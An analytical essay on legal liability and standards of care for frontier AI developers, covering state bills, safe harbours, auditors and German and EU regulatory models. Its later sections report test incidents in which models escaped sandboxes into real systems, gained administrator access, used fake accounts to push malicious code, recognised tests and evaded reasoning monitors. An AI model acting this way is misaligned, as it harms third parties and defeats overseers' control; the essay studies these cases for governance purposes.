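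The bill also listed what a court should consider: how good the developer's safety protocol was, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None of these factors was conclusive. Negligence law already treats custom and company policies in much the same way, but the bill usefully required courts to compare protocols, so a developer could not have defended itself merely by keeping weak promises.

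California's SB 1047 would have changed enforcement more than the level of care required of developers. It would have let the attorney general sue over a violation that posed an imminent threat to public safety, even before anyone was hurt. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by cost and size, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings.

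### Publishing a framework and keeping to it

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the vetoed bill as a stricter version of SB 53. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, said SB 53 moved away from liability and towards transparency, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*.

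The main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. These developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The state can therefore penalise a developer for breaking its own rules, but the developer largely chooses those rules and can reduce its risk of penalties by promising less.

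The act is similarly mild about recognised standards. According to the official digest on CalMatters' website, the framework must describe how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". A developer seems to satisfy this clause if it accurately describes a modest approach. Following a standard also does not protect a developer from liability.

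Only the attorney general can seek the act's civil penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. Employees can sue over retaliation for whistleblowing, but injured people have to rely on negligence law.

New York's RAISE Act was originally closer to SB 1047. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the version legislators passed in June 2025 required reasonable safeguards and prohibited developers from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

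New York's governor signed the amendments to the state's frontier AI act on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It now closely follows California's in many respects, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Large developers must "implement, publish, and adhere to" a framework (Davis Polk, 2026). Like California's act, it leaves enforcement to the state and gives victims no right to sue under it.

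New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the act. In California, an agency reports each year on whether the law needs updating, but the legislature must make any changes. New York could therefore tighten its requirements faster, though officials would need enough technical knowledge to do it well.

Federal action could still override both laws. On 11 December 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Overriding either law would take an act of Congress or a court ruling, because an executive order cannot repeal a state statute.

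### Complete defences and presumptions

A safe harbour is a statutory rule that protects a firm from some or all liability if it follows a named standard. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 is the classic American example. A business sued in tort because poor security led to a breach of personal data has a complete defence if its written security programme reasonably conforms to one of the frameworks named in the act, which include NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and the ISO 27000 standards. The business must prove that it conformed, but if it succeeds, the claim fails even if a jury would have thought the security careless. When a standards body revises a framework, the business has a year to conform to the new version.

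Connecticut adopted a narrower safe harbour in 2021. A business that follows a recognised framework is generally safe from punitive damages, but it still has to compensate victims for their losses.

The AI act that Colorado passed in 2024, and later postponed, required developers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. If the attorney general sued a developer that had complied with the act's documentation and disclosure duties, the court would presume that the developer had taken such care unless the attorney general proved otherwise (a rebuttable presumption). A separate defence covered companies that found and corrected their own violation while following NIST's AI framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent.

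The Texas act, in force since January 2026, mainly targets people who build or use AI with harmful intentions, for example to encourage self-harm. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through adversarial testing, or through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. Only the attorney general can sue under the act.

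None of these laws would help the developer in the malware example. Ohio's defence applies to breaches of personal data, and the Colorado and Texas provisions apply to suits brought by each state under its own act. In a negligence suit over the spoiled food, compliance with NIST's framework would still only be evidence of care.

A Senate bill, S. 2081, would give developers broader protection for one kind of use. According to Congress Docket's summary, they would be immune from claims over AI errors in professional services unless they acted recklessly or wilfully. A developer would lose this immunity if it failed to update its documentation within 30 days of releasing a new version, or of discovering a new material failure that then caused harm. The 30-day deadline suits a technology that changes every few months much better than the year that Ohio allows.

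### Protection through private certifiers

Under California's SB 813, proposed in 2025, the attorney general would have approved private organisations to certify AI models, each organisation with its own plan for assessing AI risks. An early version gave developers a defence against claims for personal injury and property damage if their model was certified at the time of the injury.

This would have let specialists update their tests without waiting for the legislature. But a developer that could choose among several certifiers would have had good reason to pick the least demanding. The state could have withdrawn a lax certifier's approval, though perhaps only after an accident revealed the problem. By then, the developer would already have had the defence against claims by that accident's victims.

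A statute can also require an audit without giving the developer any protection in court. Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in 2026, and IAPP's *A View from DC* identifies independent audits as the main feature distinguishing it from the California and New York laws. The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft of June 2026, went further. According to DLA Piper's *US Federal*, it would have required large developers to hire "independent verification organizations" licensed and supervised by a federal office. These auditors would have checked compliance with the law and judged whether the developer's framework was adequate, which no one does under a pure disclosure law.

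The draft would have pre-empted some state laws on frontier development for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that it exempted laws of "general applicability", which should include ordinary negligence law. The draft's sponsors, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred it to committee on 23 July.

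Licensing auditors makes them less likely to compete by offering easy audits, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that, because there are only about five frontier labs, government assessment could be faster to set up than a private audit market and more independent. That seems right if the government can recruit enough experts.

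### The White House accord

The federal government currently relies on promises. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The dates came later, in a White House statement of 3 December that Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

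| What each company has promised | Due by |
|---|---|
| An in-house team that checks the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| A published timetable for introducing technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum company standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent board members (a goal, not a firm promise) | 31 January 2027 |

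These commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. The minimum standards are internal, so they could differ among the six companies. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

The accord also leaves open who may act as an auditor and what counts as independence. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment company Schellman, raises the case of a firm that helped design the controls it later reviews, or that agrees to ignore the largest risks. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) wants auditors to meet minimum qualifications, disclose commercial ties and state in their reports what they left out. Her company sells this kind of service and would gain from such rules, but the accord does leave these questions unanswered. A jury shown a favourable audit would also need to know the auditor's qualifications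 and commercial ties, and what the audit left out.

The accord does not directly change the standard of care, but it could matter in a lawsuit. Once six large companies have hired outside auditors, a seventh will find it harder to argue that such audits are impractical. A signatory that ignored its auditor's warning would also be in a worse position than one that received no warning.

### The bill that Anthropic circulated

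In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check developers' models. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result, and that evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours.

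To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that Anthropic's draft bill would let evaluators certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act would license them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects auditors under the draft to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. The department could never set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe, and the draft would pre-empt state laws such as SB 53 and RAISE, so only Congress could correct evaluators' methods if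 they fell behind.

The draft is not a safe harbour against damages, however. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said that it "preserves the role of state common law on liability" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*), so victims could still sue for negligence. Cimino also said Anthropic would revise the wording on pre-emption to make clear that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators. No member of Congress has yet introduced the draft, and it has no legal force.

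### One accident under different rules

Suppose a state names an AI safety framework in 2027, and the developer in the malware example follows all of it. The framework does not mention malware filters. During 2028 most of the developer's rivals install one. In January 2029 the standards body adds the filter to its framework, but the developer still leaves it out. In June a criminal uses the model to write the worm, and the cold-storage company loses $3 million of food.

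| Rule in force | Effect of following the 2027 framework | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| No safe harbour | Evidence of care | The jury weighs it against the rivals' filters and the revised framework, and may find negligence |
| Rebuttable presumption | The court presumes reasonable care | The same evidence may rebut the presumption |
| Complete defence, with a year to adopt revisions | The developer is not liable | The cold-storage company bears the loss |
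| Complete defence through a certificate | The developer is not liable if its certificate was valid | The result depends on whether the certifier had insisted on the filter |

In the third row, the developer wins even though the framework has called for the filter for five months. The trial would be about whether the developer had conformed to the older version, and the jury would never decide whether leaving out the filter was careless.

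The second row differs less from the first than it may seem. A person suing for negligence already has to prove carelessness, so presuming care adds little unless the statute also requires stronger evidence to rebut it. The presumption might still help a judge dismiss weak claims before trial. It therefore helps developers much less than a complete defence would, and gives them less reason to adopt the framework.

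### The case for a safe harbour

Developers cannot know in advance what a jury will think reasonable. Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that judges could greatly extend liability for AI without any legislature voting on it. He suggests two compromises. In the first, developers would accept a central regulator in return for a complete safe harbour or firm limits on liability. In the second, companies or a standards body would establish best practices that protect whoever meets them. He sees an advantage in the second because a start-up with a better idea could ignore the practices and rely on insurance.

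Protection can also persuade companies to adopt precautions they would otherwise skip. The earlier figures for the malware filter show how. The filter costs $20 million a year and reduces the yearly chance of a $5 billion worm from 1% to 0.4%. Suppose that after such a worm, courts would hold the developer liable 45% of the time if it had no filter, and by mistake 25% of the time if it had one. If the developer could pay the damages in full, its expected yearly costs would be:

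| | Without the filter | With the filter | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safe harbour | $22.5 million | $25 million | Leave it out |
| Safe harbour that requires the filter | $22.5 million | $20 million | Install it |
| Safe harbour that does not mention the filter | $0 | $20 million | Leave it out |

In the second row, the safe harbour works because it removes the $5 million that the careful developer expected to lose through mistaken verdicts. In the third row, if courts became more accurate and held a developer without a filter liable 80% of the time, leaving the filter out would cost $40 million with no safe harbour, so the developer would install it. Under a safe harbour that does not mention the filter, the developer would pay nothing for leaving it out. A complete defence therefore helps when the framework is better than the courts, and does harm when the framework omits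 something a court would have noticed.

### The case against

Frameworks for frontier AI will often miss dangers, because the dangers change with each generation of models. A safe harbour discourages developers from doing more than the framework requires, since further precautions cost money and bring no more legal protection. Van der Merwe and colleagues accept that a legislature may decide to shield developers that comply with regulation, but they advise caution, partly because liability gives companies an incentive to do more than regulators require.

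The promised certainty is also hard to deliver. NIST's AI framework leaves so much to each organisation that a court would have to decide whether the developer had followed it, which could be as unpredictable as deciding whether the developer had been careful. Legislators could name a more precise standard, such as a list of tests with pass marks, but it would become outdated sooner. Ohio's approach works tolerably for data security because many basic measures, such as encryption and access controls, have stayed useful for years.

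Ball favours letting developers and customers divide many risks by contract, but a reader of his essay objected that the central dispute is between a careless developer and an injured third party who has no contract with it. A law that shields the developer leaves the loss with the victim, who could not have made the model safer. This is a strong objection to a complete defence, but a weaker one to a rule like Connecticut's, which still lets victims seek compensation.

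Ball concedes that liability gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent the most extreme harms, because managers tend not to think about such costs. He takes this as a reason to consider collective insurance, as in the nuclear industry, or technical standards written specifically for catastrophic risks. But this weak incentive is not a reason to protect developers from lawsuits over those harms. If the threat of damages already has little effect, a safe harbour gives developers little reason to take better precautions, and legislators would do better to make the precautions compulsory.

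A legislature that still wanted a safe harbour could limit the damage by offering a presumption instead of a complete defence, and by ending the protection once the developer knew of a danger that the framework did not cover. The 30-day rule in S. 2081 is a step in this direction, but it only requires the developer to update its documents. A stricter version would require the developer to fix the problem or stop offering the model for the dangerous use. Developers might avoid looking for new dangers that could end their protection, so the protection would also have to depend on continued testing by someone they did not control.

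## Who decides what current best practice is

A duty to follow current best practice means little until someone decides what that practice is. Six kinds of body could do this for frontier AI. They differ in what they know, whom they depend on, how quickly they can decide, who can hold them to account and how much legal weight their decisions have.

| Decider | Knowledge | Independence | Speed | Accountability | Legal weight |
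|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courts with expert witnesses | Deep on one accident, thin on the rest of the industry | High, but the experts may have worked for developers | Years | Appeals, published reasons | Binds the parties, may set a precedent |
| Regulators | Can demand documents, but lack specialists | High in law, exposed to lobbying | Months to years | Legislatures and courts | Orders and fines |
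| Standards bodies | Broad, largely from companies' engineers | Mixed | Years | Weak outside their own membership | Evidence; in the EU sometimes a presumption |
| Industry groups | First-hand | Low | Months | Members only | Evidence of custom |
| Government AI institutes | Their own tests | High towards companies, lower towards ministers | Weeks to months | Governments | Evidence |
| Independent evaluators | Whatever the developer lets them see | Disputed | Weeks to months | Mainly reputation | Evidence |

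Companies know the most about current best practice, but they also gain the most from a lenient standard. Courts can bind a company but may take years to decide a case. No single body does well on every criterion, so a legal system has to divide the work among several.

### Industry groups and government institutes

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The Forum publishes reports on subjects such as testing for biological dangers, and its members have agreed to tell one another about vulnerabilities and threats. If a Forum report recommended a precaution, that would be strong evidence against a member that didn't take it. The lack of a recommendation would be much weaker evidence in a member's favor, since the members may not want to pay for the precaution.

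Government institutes can produce their own evidence. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 an exercise in retrieving protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

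The institute and Anthropic each published an analysis in October. Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. A court would need to know which explanation is right, because other developers ought to copy the training if it made the difference, but passing the test is poor evidence of care if the models recognised it. If Anthropic alone had analysed the runs, outsiders might have heard only one explanation.

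The institute had deliberately left the internet connection on, which was its standard practice then but no longer is. Someone therefore needs to check a government tester's methods too. The British government also set up the institute without a statutory power to demand models, so a developer that disliked its findings could refuse the next test.

### Nuclear licensing after Wyhl

The *Kalkar* decision left the assessment of nuclear risk to the executive, but German courts still had to decide how closely to check it. This proved hard in the case of the nuclear power station planned at Wyhl, on the upper Rhine. In 1977 an administrative court in Freiburg revoked the plant's first partial permit because the design had no shield against a bursting reactor vessel. The appeal court in Mannheim heard the experts again and in 1982 upheld the permit without the shield. On 19 December 1985 the Federal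 Administrative Court agreed with the appeal court and explained why judges should not normally settle such disputes.

Under the German arrangement, expert committees first write detailed technical rules. The main committee, the Nuclear Safety Standards Commission (KTA), gives equal numbers of seats to manufacturers, operators, public authorities, expert organisations and a mixed group of other interests. A rule needs a five-sixths majority, so any of the five groups can block it if all its members vote against it. Operators therefore cannot pass a lenient rule over the authorities' objections, but they can block a strict one.

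The licensing authority then investigates and evaluates the particular plant's risk, taking minority scientific views into account. Courts come last, and their review is limited. The Wyhl dispute partly concerned a federal guideline for calculating the radiation dose that neighbours would receive. Hwang (2011), in *Normkonkretisierende Verwaltungsvorschriften im Umweltrecht*, explains that such a guideline binds judges within the limits of the statute. Judges check only whether the guideline rests on a non-arbitrary investigation and leads to sufficiently cautious estimates.

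The Wyhl plant was never built, but according to IPPNW, the court hearing the case against the Biblis plant still relied on the Wyhl judgment in 2008. The judgment has not led judges to approve every permit. In 1998 the Federal Administrative Court confirmed the annulment of a permit for the Mülheim-Kärlich plant because the authority had not properly investigated the earthquake risk. The judges did not have to estimate that risk themselves to reach this decision.

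Hwang objects that this restraint makes the statute less binding on officials. If judges mainly ask whether the science has advanced or the case is unusual, the act gives the authority power without limiting it. The objection would be more serious for AI, because the authority would often have to rely on the company it regulates for its facts.

### Expert opinions given in advance

German judges had earlier tried a simpler approach, treating official technical rules as expert opinions given in advance (*antizipierte Sachverständigengutachten*). The lawyer Rüdiger Breuer proposed this in 1978, and the Federal Administrative Court took up the idea in a case about a coal-fired power station at Voerde. A judge would ordinarily appoint an expert to determine what concentration of sulphur dioxide is harmful. But the government had already consulted many experts before setting its air quality limits,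 so the judge could take the limits as their answer. Courts did not have to repeat the inquiry in every case, and were less likely to contradict one another.

An expert opinion is evidence about facts, which a party can rebut, whereas a pollution limit also contains a political decision about how much harm people should accept. In the Wyhl judgment, the court stopped comparing guidelines of this kind to expert opinions and said that the guidelines make the statute's requirements specific. It later added conditions, which Hwang quotes. The executive must have consulted broadly to collect existing experience and scientific knowledge, and must have taken account of the results. The guideline must also not have become outdated through later scientific progress.

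The court was warier of private standards. In a 1987 case about road noise, it noted that companies' representatives sit on DIN's committees and bring their interests with them. Judges should therefore not accept a DIN standard uncritically as a summary of expert knowledge.

A Frontier Model Forum report would fail these conditions, since no public authority adopts it and the companies control the process. The EU code of practice comes closer to meeting them, because independent experts drafted it after a wide consultation and the Commission found it adequate. But a guideline loses its force once it is scientifically out of date, which for frontier AI could happen between one model and the next.

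### Best available techniques

EU pollution law relies more on measurements. Under the Industrial Emissions Directive, a European Commission office in Seville coordinates an exchange of information between governments, industry and environmental groups. A working group for each industry agrees which processes and pollutants to examine. Operators fill in questionnaires about individual plants, giving measured emissions and details of the equipment. The office compares the answers and drafts a document on the techniques that perform best at an acceptable cost. The working group comments on the draft, and members who still disagree can put their reasons on record. The member states then vote, and the Commission adopts the main conclusions as a binding decision.

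The conclusions usually give a range of emissions that plants using the best techniques achieve, and let the operator choose the technique. For existing large power stations that burn pulverised coal, the 2017 range was 65 to 150 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per cubic metre of flue gas, averaged over a year. Authorities then had four years to update permits to match. They could allow higher emissions only if a plant's location or technical features made compliance disproportionately expensive. Most authorities tended to choose the lenient end of such ranges, so a 2024 amendment requires them to set the strictest limit the plant can achieve.

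An advantage of this system is that engineers establish what good plants achieve, and governments vote on the standard every plant must meet. But the process is slow. The review for large power stations began in 2011, and existing plants had until 2021 to comply.

### Why frontier AI is harder

The best tenth of 300 power stations is 30 plants, and a result that all 30 achieve is unlikely to be a fluke. The best fifth of five leading AI developers is a single company, whose good result might come from a better safeguard, an easier test or customers who seldom attack the model. A published range would also reveal a lot about individual companies, since each could remove its own figure and guess whose the others were. A model may also behave better when it detects a test, whereas the nitrogen oxides in a chimney do not change when an inspector arrives.

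Much of the evidence is also unpublished. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes an example from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the blocking also switched off the logging, so flagged conversations never reached a reviewer. Anthropic later had a model search the conversations. It flagged 1,197 as high risk, all but 62 of which came from the company's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards.

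The result is fairly reassuring, but a survey of developers' published safeguards in 2025 would have recorded the filters as working. The same report disclosed Model 2, which Anthropic had no plans to release and which a body examining only products on sale would have missed.

Practice also changes within months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons, and new rules on redaction and outside review, all introduced since its previous report in February. The power-station review took about six years to reach its conclusions. Anthropic would publish about twelve reports in that time at a rate of one every six months.

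A faster procedure could still borrow from the Seville process if it covered narrow subjects, such as protecting model weights or monitoring agents. Under the 2024 amendment, competitors do not see sensitive business data, which go only to the Commission and to officials and representatives of health and environmental groups who have signed a confidentiality agreement. The AI Office and a few outside evaluators could examine developers' test results on similar terms.

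### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Outside evaluators already do some of this work at the developers' pace. In October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed Anthropic's argument that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe. The reviewers relied solely on the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

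The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would probably have overrated the company's precautions.

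For the standard of care, the reasons a model was judged "low risk" matter more than the judgment itself. A model too weak to cause a disaster is safe even if its developer is careless, but the developer's methods may fail with the next model. A regulator that recorded only "low risk" would not know that the model was safe only because it was weak.

METR has since had much better access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team (Akinai 2026, in Japanese). METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had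 made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the July models had crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares how the public and private versions of the August report described the speed of Anthropic's research. In the public version, the company wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator. "Less than two" and "about two" both describe 1.97 correctly, but they give different impressions of how close the company was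 to doubling its speed.

Outside scrutiny can uncover incidents before the evaluator reports anything. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests, and found three. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it discovered a fourth while assembling further transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator. The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

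Reviewing one company can show whether its precautions are adequate, but identifying the best practice requires comparing several companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. METR's *Updates* lists separate three-week exercises in which testers attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents, and found new weaknesses at both. Repeated exercises like these could give a regulator something close to the plant data collected in Seville.

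### Capture by the companies

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks METR is too close to Anthropic to act as a check on it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Unlike a bank, which cannot send its supervisors away, Anthropic can end METR's access.

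METR's record is some evidence that it is independent. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and the autumn reviews were also critical. A captured reviewer would be unlikely to write such criticism. But METR agreed each time that the risk itself was low, so its criticism gave Anthropic no immediate reason to hold back a model. Staying independent will be harder when METR thinks a profitable model is too dangerous to use.

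Older arrangements have the same problem. In 2015 Greenpeace found that 183 of the 352 members of the Seville working group on large power stations worked for the regulated companies or their lobby groups. Final votes by governments, published disagreements and the KTA's blocking minorities reduce the danger. For evaluators, the most useful reform would be a legal right of access that the developer cannot revoke. METR raised funding commitments of around $71 million in six months, so developers probably influence it less through money than by controlling what it can see.

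### The lowest custom and the limits of competition law

If the law bases its standard on what developers usually do, each developer has a reason to do less and hope the others follow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports a complaint of this kind from the safety advocate Nathan Calvin, who points out that the third version of Anthropic's safety framework dropped the company's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility. He argues that Anthropic has accepted costly precautions and that its example raises the bar for the whole industry, which he calls a "race to the top".

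Amodei's theory may well explain why some safeguards spread, but a legal standard tied to the most careful developer would fall whenever that developer became less careful. Binding conclusions like those on power stations don't have this problem, because they stay in force until governments vote to change them. Courts can also refuse to treat a lax custom as reasonable, as Judge Hand did in the tugs case.

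Developers could instead agree on a higher standard, but competition law restricts agreements between rivals. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. An agreement among AI developers not to test for dangers beyond a fixed list could look much the same.

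American courts have also punished companies for manipulating a standard. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against a proposal to allow plastic conduit in its model code. The proposal failed, 394 to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to give Allied Tube, one of the steel conduit makers, immunity from antitrust law.

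These cases still allow companies to agree on substantive safety standards. Under the Commission's guidelines, a standard does not normally restrict competition if anyone affected can take part, the procedure is transparent and companies remain free not to follow the result. The Frontier Model Forum could publish test methods on those terms. A joint promise to delay new models would be legally riskier, even if the members made it out of caution, because it would restrict what customers can buy. Developers that want a common pause would be safer asking legislators to require one.

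### Judges without technical training

A judge who has never studied machine learning may have to decide a dispute about frontier AI in which paid experts contradict each other. German courts normally appoint their own expert, and American federal judges may but rarely do. Appointing an expert helps only if the court can find someone who knows the field and does not depend on a developer.

The German nuclear cases suggest that it is better to give judges easier questions. In the Mülheim-Kärlich case, they had to identify a missing investigation, which did not require calculating the strength of an earthquake. Similarly, a judge could understand from METR's October review that the tests might have missed misalignment without knowing how to detect it. The judge could then ask what the developer did after learning this and whether it consulted anyone who disagreed. An American jury would still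 have to decide whether the developer's response was reasonable, but it would be judging something more definite than two experts' forecasts. A court can also order a developer to produce relevant evidence that an evaluator saw but could not publish.

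## Which level of care fits which AI safety duty

No court has yet assigned AI safety measures to the three German levels of care, so the placements in this table are original analysis, not a statement of law. The table puts each measure at the lowest level that would oblige a developer to take it. Most measures appear more than once because a simple version can be well established while a demanding one is not yet achievable.

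| Measure | Accepted rules of technology | State of technology | Only at the state of science and technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | Some testing before release | Tests that bring out a model's full abilities, with new tasks once models master the old ones | Proof that a model lacks a dangerous ability |
| Misuse safeguards | Training the model to refuse, simple filters | Several layers, tested against people trying to get around them | Safeguards that make serious misuse practically impossible |
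| Security of weights | Encryption, restricted access | Multi-factor authentication, intrusion detection, barriers against the developer's own models | Protection against a hostile government |
| Isolation of test environments | Disconnecting the machines and checking that they are offline | Live monitoring, several independent barriers | Isolation that holds against unknown software flaws |
| Alignment assessment | None yet | Tests of behaviour before internal use and before release | Proof that a model will behave safely outside the tests |
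| Interpretability checks of alignment | None yet | None yet | Any check that scientists come to consider necessary |

### The evidence for each measure

Only seven of the twelve safety frameworks in METR's comparison state an intention to bring out a model's full abilities during testing, but developers' reports suggest that some testing before release is common. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, for example, covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The practice is still rather new to count as an accepted rule. Anthropic, for instance, began its cybersecurity evaluations only in February 2025.

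Such tests can reveal a danger in time for the developer to act. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its GPT-6 Astra model scored 100% on a public hacking benchmark. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws and had experts try the model on well-protected systems. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the company's highest risk level for hacking, the first of its models to do so, and delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen the safeguards.

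All twelve frameworks include safeguards against misuse. When OpenAI tried to trick its models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. But attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 91.5% chance of refusal, Astra would refuse ten in a row only about 41% of the time (0.915¹⁰). OpenAI therefore also uses software to scan for misuse and treats suspicious accounts more strictly. Developers still lack a common scale for rating the tricks that get past safeguards, though OpenAI says it is working on one with other companies.

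Eleven frameworks cover the security of model weights, and much of that work uses methods already proven in other industries. OpenAI now also encrypts the saved copies of Astra that it makes during development. A newer problem is that the model itself may be the attacker. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company's models gained administrator access to one of its research clusters in July.

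Alignment assessments are less reliable. When OpenAI gave its models a nearly impossible task and tempted them to attack surrounding systems instead, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. But Anthropic admits that its checks before release did not reveal how badly Claude Mythos 5 would later behave, and it calls building representative alignment tests an open research problem. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra has more control over what appears in its written reasoning and can sometimes evade the monitors that read it. Assessments work well enough for the law to require them, but a good result is only weak evidence of safety.

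Interpretability researchers try to infer what a model is doing from its internal activity. Anthropic used such methods to study Mythos 5 after the event and found weak signs that the model's statements did not match its internal state. A regulator could hardly allow or refuse a release on such weak evidence. Simpler tools are more developed, and OpenAI already uses classifiers of internal activity to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Even the highest German level of care would make interpretability checks compulsory only if scientists considered them necessary.

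### The 2026 test incidents

The evidence on isolation comes mostly from failures. To measure hacking ability, testers ask a model to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden information. They usually switch off the safeguards that protect a released model, to see what the model itself can do. The test is safe only if the model cannot reach real systems, or leaves them alone if it can.

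| Tester | What the models did | How they reached the internet | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | Exploited previously unknown software flaws | A security alert on 19 July |
| Anthropic | Entered outside systems in four incidents | Someone had left a connection open by mistake | The company's own review after OpenAI's disclosure |
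| Meta | Entered another company's systems | The same mistake, according to the testing partner | Meta confirmed it in August |
| Google | Entered three companies' systems in May | An unintended connection | Google confirmed it in September |
| UK AI Security Institute | Acted against real people and organisations | The institute had deliberately allowed access | Its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July |

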